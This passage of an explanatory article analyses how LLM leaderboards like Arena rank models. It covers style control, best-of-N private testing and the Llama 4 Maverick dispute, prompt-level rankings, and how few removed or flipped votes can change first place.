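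To find a stable list, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. It samples users and builds a lottery over short lists of models, chosen so that few users would prefer any single outside model to the list drawn.
2. It picks the list from the lottery that satisfies the most users. A user counts as satisfied if her favourite on that list is at least as good, to her, as her favourite on roughly a quarter of the lists the lottery might draw.
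3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with a list about half as long.

The lists from all the rounds together make up the top k. To produce a full ranking, one version runs the algorithm for lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, and adds the new names from each list in turn. A second version adds one model per round.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the condition. When estimation errors are small, it allows up to about 19/k of users to prefer an outside model to the list, compared with 1/k under the condition, so it rules out nothing for a list of 18 or fewer models. For a full ranking, the limit is four times as high and rules out nothing in the top 75. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it performs in simulations.

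In their main simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues used the 20 highest-ranked models from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes. They created one group of simulated users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, took the group's typical ranking from the votes in that category, and let individual users vary around it. When users within a group differed little, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed to meet the condition for lists of the top four and top five models. Both versions of the new method met it for lists of every length.

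The category rankings suggest why Bradley-Terry failed. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that together made up 30% of users, but sixth in the pooled ranking. That share is below the limit for a top three but above it for a top four or five. The harm to these users seems slight, though, because the larger group's second choice, the final Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first in the pooled ranking, and the smaller group's second choice came second. Local stability considers whether users would prefer another model, but not how strongly.

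Running the method on a real arena would also be demanding. It chooses each user's next pair based on her earlier answers, so it can't use votes already collected. In example runs with simulated users, the first version needed 39,080 users with a median of 24 comparisons each, and the second needed 74,150 with a median of five. The simulated users always voted according to a fixed personal ranking, which real voters wouldn't do.

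### Rankings by topic and by prompt

The simplest way to account for the prompt is to fit a separate set of scores to the votes in each category, as category leaderboards do. A model's prompt term is then its category score minus its overall score. Arena added categories for web development in 2026, after an analysis of more than 250,000 prompts, because a combined leaderboard hid differences between the tasks.

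The boards depend on how the site sorts its prompts. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts from its coding category that looked like code but weren't about coding, and applied the new rule to old votes too. A category can also be too broad. Requests for a one-line spreadsheet formula and for a complete game both count as coding, although they may favour different models.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Frick, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the categories with a prediction for each prompt. A language model takes the prompt as input and produces a Bradley-Terry score for every model on the leaderboard. Training adjusts the language model so that the gaps between its scores predict votes as well as possible. A prompt with a single vote is still useful, because the language model can learn from thousands of similar prompts. A tenant could type in her request about the boiler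 and get a ranking for that request.

Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, take a middle course. They sort prompts into clusters, using both the meaning of the text and the results of the comparisons. Each cluster has its own Bradley-Terry scores. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It refits each cluster's scores and typical meaning from the prompts assigned to it.
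2. It reassigns the prompts, favouring clusters whose scores predict a prompt's results and whose typical meaning is close to the prompt's own.

A prompt can belong partly to several clusters. If a prompt is 70% in a cluster where model A beats model B 80% of the time and 30% in a cluster where A wins 40% of the time, A's predicted win rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%. In one case, the method split a group of advanced chemistry questions into those that mostly involved interpreting laboratory data and those that mostly involved designing something under constraints.

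Wu and colleagues tested the clusters on held-out prompts. The table shows how much each kind of clustering reduced prediction error compared with a single Bradley-Terry ranking for all prompts. In the last two columns, the method also used the result of one comparison on the held-out prompt to predict the others.

| Benchmark | Clusters from text, new prompt's text only | Clusters from text and results, new prompt's text only | Clusters from text, plus one comparison | Clusters from text and results, plus one comparison |
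|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10.5% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 26.2% |
| RouterBench | 6.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 31.1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 21.0% |

Most of the gain depends on the extra comparison. When prompts were assigned to clusters using only their text, the new clusters did barely better than clusters based on meaning alone. A new prompt on an arena usually gets just one vote, so using that vote to choose the cluster would leave no vote to predict.

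The extra comparison also makes the paper's other results harder to interpret. The clusters beat human subject labels by 17.6 percentage points on average, but the label-based rankings didn't get an extra comparison. The method also beat a version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard that the researchers trained themselves using a small language model, but it seems to have had the same advantage in that test.

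The comparisons came from an AI judge's marks for answers to test questions, not from human votes. Such questions mostly test whether a model can find the right answer, so the gains may not carry over to letters, where tastes differ more. Separate rankings for the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, predicted new results worse than a single ranking did, a finding relevant to any category board. In the clustering tests, 20 to 50 clusters were enough, and many more made the estimates noisier.

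### How style control works

Style terms allow for features of the two answers themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced Arena's version, called style control, which began with four features: length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between the answers:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

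A 20-token difference in length counts as 0.02 on this measure when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients could be compared.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

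Length matters far more than the other style features. If the rescaling divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer gains 43 Elo points when its relative length is one standard deviation above the value for two equally long answers. That would let it win 56% of battles between equally good models. A difference of one standard deviation in lists adds only about 5 points.

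In the same regression, the model scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. This table shows how ranks on the overall leaderboard changed in August 2024, when tied models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
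| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when the regression included only formatting and two when it included only length, even though length has the largest coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both how its style differs from its opponents' and how much voters care about the feature.

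Arena later tried controlling for emojis and tone as well, using a language model to sort answers into five levels of tone from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A single coefficient for tone can't account for such requests because it applies the same effect to every prompt.

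The same approach works for influences outside the text. Scale AI uses it to control for how long an answer takes to load, and Arena uses it to correct for position and for the company behind earlier turns.

### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

Evidence suggests that style can mislead voters. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that language models can rank higher on Arena by exploiting a preference for lists, bold text and emojis. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It proposes rating qualities such as accuracy separately, which improved AI judges' verdicts but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers.

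But length can be part of what makes an answer good. A tenant may prefer a letter that cites the landlord's legal duty and sets a deadline, and those details make the letter longer. Length can also be a by-product of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which may make its answer both longer and more accurate.

The votes alone don't show whether voters preferred an answer for its length or for the useful content that made it longer. Suppose A's answer is longer than B's in 60% of their battles and the same length in the rest. A wins 70% of the battles where its answer is longer and 50% of the others, or 62% overall, which gives it a lead of 85 points. Style control would attribute the whole lead to length and rate the models equal. That correction is right if voters simply preferred longer answers, but it takes away credit that A earned if its longer answers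 contained useful advice that B left out.

A feature's coefficient can partly reflect the effect of another feature that was left out of the regression. Leaving out length, for example, more than triples the coefficient for lists, from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists. The coefficient for length can likewise reflect the effect of accuracy or completeness, which the regression doesn't include. LMSYS acknowledges this and hoped to run randomised trials. A trial could show voters longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content.

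Whether the ordinary or the adjusted score is more useful therefore depends on how the model will be used. Someone who uses a chatbot without giving it instructions about style gets its usual length and formatting, so the ordinary score better predicts which answers she will prefer, if her preferences resemble those of Arena's voters. The adjusted score may be more useful to a company that will tell the model how long its answers should be.

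### The cost in votes

Style control needs few extra votes, because it adds only a handful of coefficients and estimates them from every battle. Separate scores for each category need far more votes. Twenty category boards for the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would have 8,520 score gaps to estimate, compared with 426 for a single board.

Scores based on only some of the prompts are less precise. Arena's Expert board, for example, uses 5.5% of prompts. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 20,000 votes has an interval of about ±5 points. If 5.5% of those votes are on expert prompts, its expert score is based on 1,100 votes and has an interval of about ±21 points, 4.3 times as wide. The model's overall score is then a better estimate of its true expert score than the Expert board's score is, unless its true overall and expert scores differ by more than about 10 points.

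Shrinkage is a compromise here as well. If models' true expert scores typically differ from their overall scores by 10 points, the best estimate weights the score from the 1,100 expert votes and the overall score about equally.

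## What happens when developers choose which scores are published?

Best-of-N submission means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Arena lets developers do this with unreleased models, which appear in battles under code names such as "goose" and "nebula". Even if every vote is honest and the versions are all equally good, the published score tends to be too high, because the developer has picked the version that benefited most from chance.

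### How much luck adds

The best score among ten equally good versions is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true score. A score's standard error is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes, by the earlier rule of thumb. The last three columns give the average excess in Elo points.

| Versions tested | Average excess in standard errors | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
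|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from one version to ten adds 1.5 standard errors, but going from ten to 50 adds only another 0.7. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it shares a result. With that many votes each, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 17 points too high, about two thirds of the gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard quoted earlier.

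This is the "lottery ticket" effect that Hays and colleagues described for copies of a model, except that a developer who tests in private can hide the lower scores.

Fresh votes on the chosen version reduce the excess, because the developer didn't use them to choose it. If the early votes stay in the calculation, an excess of 14 points after 3,000 votes falls to 7 after another 3,000, and to between 1 and 2 after another 27,000. If only fresh votes count, the excess disappears at once, but the score is less precise until enough of them arrive.

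### Luck and real differences

In practice the versions differ, because near the end of a project a developer usually has several candidates from slightly different final rounds of training. Some will suit Arena's voters better than others, and the best score then reflects both quality and luck. The table shows the average result of testing 20 versions with 3,000 votes each. The spread is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores.

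| Spread of true scores | Published score above the average version | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 27 | 52 | 49 | 3 |

When the versions a developer tests differ more in quality, the published score is higher but luck contributes less to it, because a version that is far better than the others will usually win on merit. The part of the increase that comes from better quality doesn't fade with new votes, because Arena's voters would go on preferring that version.

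Testing several versions to find the best one is legitimate, but it can still rank developers misleadingly. Suppose developer A's versions average 1,200 points with a spread of 27, and it tests 20 of them and releases the best. Developer B's versions average 1,220 points, and it tests only one. A's released model will have a true score of about 1,249 and should beat B's about 54% of the time, so ranking it first is correct. But B makes better models on average, and with 20 tests and the same spread, it would have reached about 1,269. For a reader who trusts Arena's voters to recognise the better model, this kind of selection is therefore mainly a problem of unequal access to testing.

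### Counting the private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the source of the earlier simulations of retired models and sparse graphs, is mainly about this practice. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes battles with private models from the data it releases, so the researchers also used a program to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

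The researchers used a program to ask both models in each battle, "Who are you?" The program then sent an easy question, such as "What is the capital of England?", and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles shouldn't have affected the scores. The researchers attributed 64 private models to ten developers and couldn't identify another 14.

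"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private model versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

A model's answers about its origin aren't always reliable. Some of Arena's private models, which pass each prompt to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another company's model built on Llama could likewise identify itself as Llama. Still, 20 of the 27 versions attributed to Meta named Llama or Meta at least eight times. The other seven, all called "unicorn-engine" with a number, did so between one and four times. Without those seven, Meta would still have twice as many versions as Google.

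The 27 versions may have been candidates for more than one place on the leaderboard. Meta announced three Llama 4 models of different sizes (Scout, Maverick and Behemoth), so it may have tested far fewer than 27 versions of each.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older and more common than their three months of data could show. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained first place for Google on the 21st. They argue that a developer could hardly take the lead twice in a week without testing several versions in parallel. That seems likely, but the dates don't show how many versions Google tested or how much choosing among them raised its scores.

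### Two tests on the real site

Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, also submitted their own models. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. The values in the last column are calculated by assuming independent errors and averaging each interval's upper and lower widths, which differ slightly.

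| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Gap with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of the 8B model | 1,069 | 1,052 | 17 ± 30 |
| Different versions of the 32B model | 1,097 | 1,059 | 38 ± 34 |

The gap between the identical copies is well within the noise. With intervals this wide, two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. In its reply, Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the intervals when they reported these scores, and that the intervals overlap. (It gave the lower score as 1,054.)

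The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a developer could exploit a gap that is due to noise. Best-of-N submission works because equally good versions get different scores by chance. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, so a developer who published only the higher score would have finished ahead of all four. The test confirms that the noise exists, though the published intervals had already shown that.

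The interval for the gap between the two versions of the 32B model only just excludes zero. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those they obtained. If they picked the most different pair from a larger set, even this gap could be due to chance. The versions probably differ somewhat, since they had different strengths on other benchmarks, but the test provides little information about how much.

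### Eleven points or a hundred?

The sharpest disagreement is over how much best-of-N submission can raise a score. Singh and colleagues simulated it by drawing the true scores of up to 50 versions from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and taking the highest. They averaged 100 runs for each number of versions. Their main text gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, but an appendix that refers to the same chart gives 50 points for 20 versions. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum.

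Arena replied that the true effect is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades to zero as new votes come in. The figures differ mainly because they are based on different assumed spreads in the versions' scores. Dividing each gain by the average excess in standard deviations gives the assumed spread.

| Claim | Versions | Gain in points | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
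| Arena's reply | 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Singh and colleagues' appendix | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Singh and colleagues' main text | 10 | 100 | 65 |

Arena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated gain comes entirely from the variance the researchers chose. Doubling the spread would indeed double the gain. The simulation also uses true scores rather than votes, so none of the gain comes from luck. Arena considers it harmless to choose between versions that really differ, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

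Arena's own simulation started from real Arena data and used identical versions, so it measures only luck. For the same case, the formula above gives 14 points. Ties may explain some of the difference from the simulation's result, because they make scores vary less. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points, but it uses √(2 ln N), which is an upper limit on the average excess. The two sides therefore roughly agree that, at 3,000 votes, luck adds between 10 and 20 points for a developer who tests 50 versions.

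They disagree about how much real versions differ, and neither has good evidence. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B is about what a spread of 27 points would typically produce, which happens to match the appendix. But a much smaller or larger spread could also produce that gap in a single pair. Arena has the scores of hundreds of private tests and could settle the question by publishing how much each developer's versions varied.

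### Was testing open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred developers. They learned of it in late 2024, after asking Arena why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few battles. In response to their criticism, Arena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Arena counted nine unreleased models it had tested for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

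In the same reply, Arena promised to say explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that its earlier public rules hadn't made this clear. A small laboratory could have read those rules and concluded that it should submit only one model and wait for the result. Even if the rule was open to every developer, the advantage may have gone to those who knew how to use it.

Arena has always been open about testing unreleased models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public ones. In another post, Arena explained that code names let companies experiment and learn which model to release.

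### The value of the data

Testing a model on Arena also provides data to its developer. A company that runs its own model sees the visitors' prompts that Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for data from 20% of its models' battles.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, about 68 times the combined share of a group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. More private versions and higher sampling rates both bring in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

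Arena disputed the researchers' figure for open models, which it quoted as 8.8%, and said the real share was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but which have more restrictive licences. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

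Old prompts are useful to a developer if voters ask similar things again. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Even when prompts don't repeat, old ones show a developer which topics and types of request are popular.

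To see how much training on such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each copy had the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and other material. The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and tested the copies on the MMLU exam questions.

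| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Gap to Llama 3.1 8B in Elo points | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. With 500 prompts, chance can't explain an improvement of that size. Arena objected that the result isn't about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with a machine judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's.

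Arena's objection has merit here, because a high correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. For instance, GPT-4o might favor a style the model learned from the Arena conversations more than people would. Given the experiment, some gain on the real site is likely, but 204 points is a poor estimate of its size.

The flat MMLU results are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the skill it is supposed to measure. MMLU tests exam knowledge, and a model could become much better at writing letters to landlords without answering any more exam questions correctly. A fairer check would use open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena. If the gain disappeared there, the model would have learned Arena's peculiarities rather than become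 a better chatbot.

Arena doesn't see the first outcome as a failure either. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing and data help models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable if those people resemble a model's eventual users, but the earlier section on voters gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

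Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, listed an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". heise online reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that this score was above GPT-4o's and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that Meta had made a different model available to download.

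Arena responded in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. Arena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer, and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the downloadable version and update its rules.

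The downloadable Maverick did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The article reproduces a post that lists it in 32nd place.

Luck can't explain a fall of that size, and new votes on the experimental version wouldn't have fixed the problem, because voters did prefer that version's answers. Its score could have been accurate, but it was mistakenly read as describing the model people could download. The battles that Arena released also let outsiders see what voters had liked. As the previous section described, controlling for emojis and tone lowered the experimental version's rank, which suggests that style accounted for part of its success.

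In Singh and colleagues' simulation of best-of-N submission, the developer releases the version that won. Meta instead gained from the winning version's score and released a different version. So even choosing between versions that really differ, which Arena regards as harmless, did not give readers a better model.

### The rules in force

Arena updated the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* on 30 April 2026 and later revised the text again. Under the version online in late October, an unreleased model gets an anonymous label and stays in battles until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately. Developers may test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints". But once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

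The table sets these rules beside what Arena promised in its reply and what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Proposal | Source | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State that all developers may test several versions | Arena | Adopted |
| List retired models publicly | Arena | Adopted |
| Label scores that rest on pre-release tests | Arena | Adopted in a different form |
| Publish the score of every version tested | Singh and colleagues | Not adopted |
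| Limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time | Singh and colleagues | No stated limit |
| Disclose how many versions a developer tested | Singh and colleagues | Not required |

Arena kept the first promise in an earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which includes the explicit sentence about testing several versions. Arena had also promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 new votes arrived. It did not introduce a label until September 2025, and it used the "preliminary" label described earlier instead, which includes neither number.

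The new label covers more models than the promised one, but readers can't tell when it will come off. Even 2,000 fresh votes might not have been enough to correct an inflated score. If a developer picked the best of 20 equally good versions after 2,000 votes each, its score would be about 15 points too high on average. If those early votes still counted, another 2,000 would only halve the error.

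The label also doesn't show how many versions the developer tested. A preliminary score could belong to the only version or to the best of 27. If readers knew the number of versions and the votes on each, they could use the first table in this section to estimate how much luck raised the score. Publishing every score would be better, because it would also show how much the versions really differed. But developers might test less if their failed experiments became public, and voters would then have fewer unreleased models to try.

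The rules against a repeat of the Maverick case are stricter. The leaderboard includes only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks of the score's publication. A developer who uses the two-week allowance must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it is retested. Developers must also keep a model available for at least 30 days. The April policy let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) for tests of a public model, but the October version omits this permission.

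Unreleased models may appear in up to 80% of battles, because every battle must include at least one public model but only 20% have to be between two public models. Arena also still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help improve them. The earlier policy capped this sharing at 20% of the votes, but the current one doesn't state a limit.

### Paying customers

Some laboratories on Arena's public leaderboard also buy evaluations from Arena, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors. Sacra warns that even the appearance of bias could damage the trust the business depends on. When Arena changed how it scores AI agents in autumn 2026, it addressed its explanation to "the community and our customers".

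Arena could favour one developer over another without altering any votes, because it decides how many private versions it has room for, how quickly it tests them and when a score stops being preliminary. A company would have an understandable reason to look after its largest customers, which creates a conflict of interest. Singh and colleagues found unequal treatment but presented no evidence that payments had caused it. They also had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard.

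Arena's main safeguard is that it has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns public votes into scores. They can't check how developers choose which scores to publish, because the released data leave out private models' battles. An auditor with access to those battles could compare how many versions paying and non-paying developers tested, and how many votes each version received.

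## How few votes can change the ranking?

Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public set of Arena votes swaps the top two models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found those two by searching for the votes that most affected the ranking. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary across random samples of votes, so it doesn't show whether removing the most influential votes would change the ranking.

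### Clear leads that depend on few votes

Suppose models A and B have been compared only with each other, and A's lead is just large enough for its 95% interval to exclude zero. The table shows roughly how many of A's wins someone would have to remove to erase the lead.

| Battles | A's lead in Elo points | Wins to remove | Share of all battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 196 | 2% |
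| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

The share of votes whose removal would erase a lead depends on the size of the lead and stays the same however many votes come in. If A wins 51% of its battles against B, removing 2% of the battles, all of them A's wins, erases the lead. This holds even after a million battles, when the lead is 20 standard errors above zero. More votes also let an arena detect smaller leads, and removing an even smaller share of votes erases those.

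### The influence of one vote

If we already know the scores of a model's opponents, one vote changes the model's own score by about:

change in score = (result − expected result) / I

The change is in log-odds, and I is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the model's battles, as in the sandwich formula. After 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, I is 250. The next vote then has these effects:

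| Opponent | Result | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | Win | +0.35 |
| Equally strong | Loss | −0.35 |
| 400 points weaker | Win | +0.06 |
| 400 points weaker | Loss | −0.63 |

A loss to a much weaker model has ten times the influence of a win over it, because the win was expected.

On a real leaderboard the opponents' scores are estimates too, so a vote between two models also slightly shifts the scores of all the others. The inverse of the matrix used for confidence intervals replaces 1/I and accounts for these indirect effects. A single fit therefore gives the approximate influence of every vote. Refitting for every possible removal would be impractical, because there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two of 57,477 votes.

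Huang and colleagues use this approximation, which Broderick and colleagues developed in 2020 for other statistical analyses, in four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and pick two models whose order is in question, starting with the closest.
2. Calculate each vote's influence on the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Refit the scores to check that the order has really changed.

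Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer. Because of the last step, every reported reversal is real. But the third step adds up the influences as if each vote's effect were independent of the others, so it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking. The reported counts are therefore upper limits on the fewest votes needed.

### Votes that decide first place

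Huang and colleagues applied the method to several Arena datasets, to basketball and tennis results, and to MT-Bench, a set of 80 written questions. Graduate students made most of MT-Bench's human judgments.

| Dataset | Judge | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Humans | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, text | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
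| Arena, images | Humans | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Humans | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Arena, search | Humans | 61 of 24,469 | 0.2% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | Humans | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both text votes went against the same version of GPT-4, in favour of two small models far down the ranking. One user had asked how to package Python code and the other wanted C++ projects for a CV. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times, so the votes may have reflected mistakes or unusual tastes. Removing two such upsets would raise a model with 1,000 battles by only about 1.3 points, so the model that benefits from their removal must already have been almost level with the leader.

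That near-tie explains only part of the sensitivity. After Huang and colleagues excluded every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader. With the models in second to fifth place excluded, they had to remove 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. The basketball result shows that rankings can be sensitive in this way even without careless judges, since the final score decides who won each game.

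Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is harder to change because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the datasets. Votes between two other models have little effect on a model's score, and an average model takes part in a third of MT-Bench's comparisons but only about 3% of those in the text dataset, which covers 64 models.

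Neither human nor machine judgments were consistently more sensitive. On Arena's text prompts, changing first place took fewer removals in the human ranking than in the machine ranking (2 against 9), but changing the top three took more (29 against 24). On MT-Bench, changing first place took fewer removals in the machine ranking. These counts depend heavily on how close the models on either side of the cut-off are, so two datasets aren't enough to show which kind of judge gives a more robust ranking.

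### Removed, flipped and added votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the search to flipped and added votes. The table gives the fewest changes they found that put a different competitor first. They stopped searching at 5% of each dataset, and for the last column they could choose the winner of each added battle.

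| Dataset | Removed | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text, human judges | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, text, machine judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Arena, images | 50 | 25 | None found |
| Arena, web development | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |

Flipping a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because it takes away a win and adds a loss. The paper labels the cases marked "none found" as robust, but the failure to find a change seems to reflect a limit of the search. In the image dataset, 5% is about 1,490 votes. If flipping 25 votes changes the leader, adding 1,490 losses to the leader surely would too. The search also needed 179 removals for web development, where Huang and colleagues needed 18. The two papers may treat ties differently, which could explain some of the gap.

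Reversing the order of two models takes far fewer vote changes than also separating their confidence intervals. On Arena's text votes, removing two votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 19 removals to put the promoted model's interval entirely above the other's. Across datasets, separating the intervals took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern under Arena's old ranking rule, which lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank. It took 29 removals to change which text models shared first place, even though a new model joining the tie counted as a change.

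The overall ranking of the text models hardly changed even when Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped 30 votes chosen to disrupt it as much as possible. Their result implies that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order, or about six when they removed 30 votes instead. "Non-robust" therefore describes individual places on a leaderboard far better than the overall order.

Removing a whole model changes the ranking more. Removing the most influential model deleted 6.2% of the text votes and changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Five places in the top ten changed. Models with more connections to others tended to have more influence. An arena that drops a retired model's votes could see similar shifts, which it can avoid by keeping the votes.

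### What chosen removals imply

When Huang and colleagues instead removed votes at random, the leader usually stayed the same. They ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing 1% of the results each time. On Arena's human text votes, that meant losing about 575 votes per trial, and first place stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials. It never changed on any other dataset.

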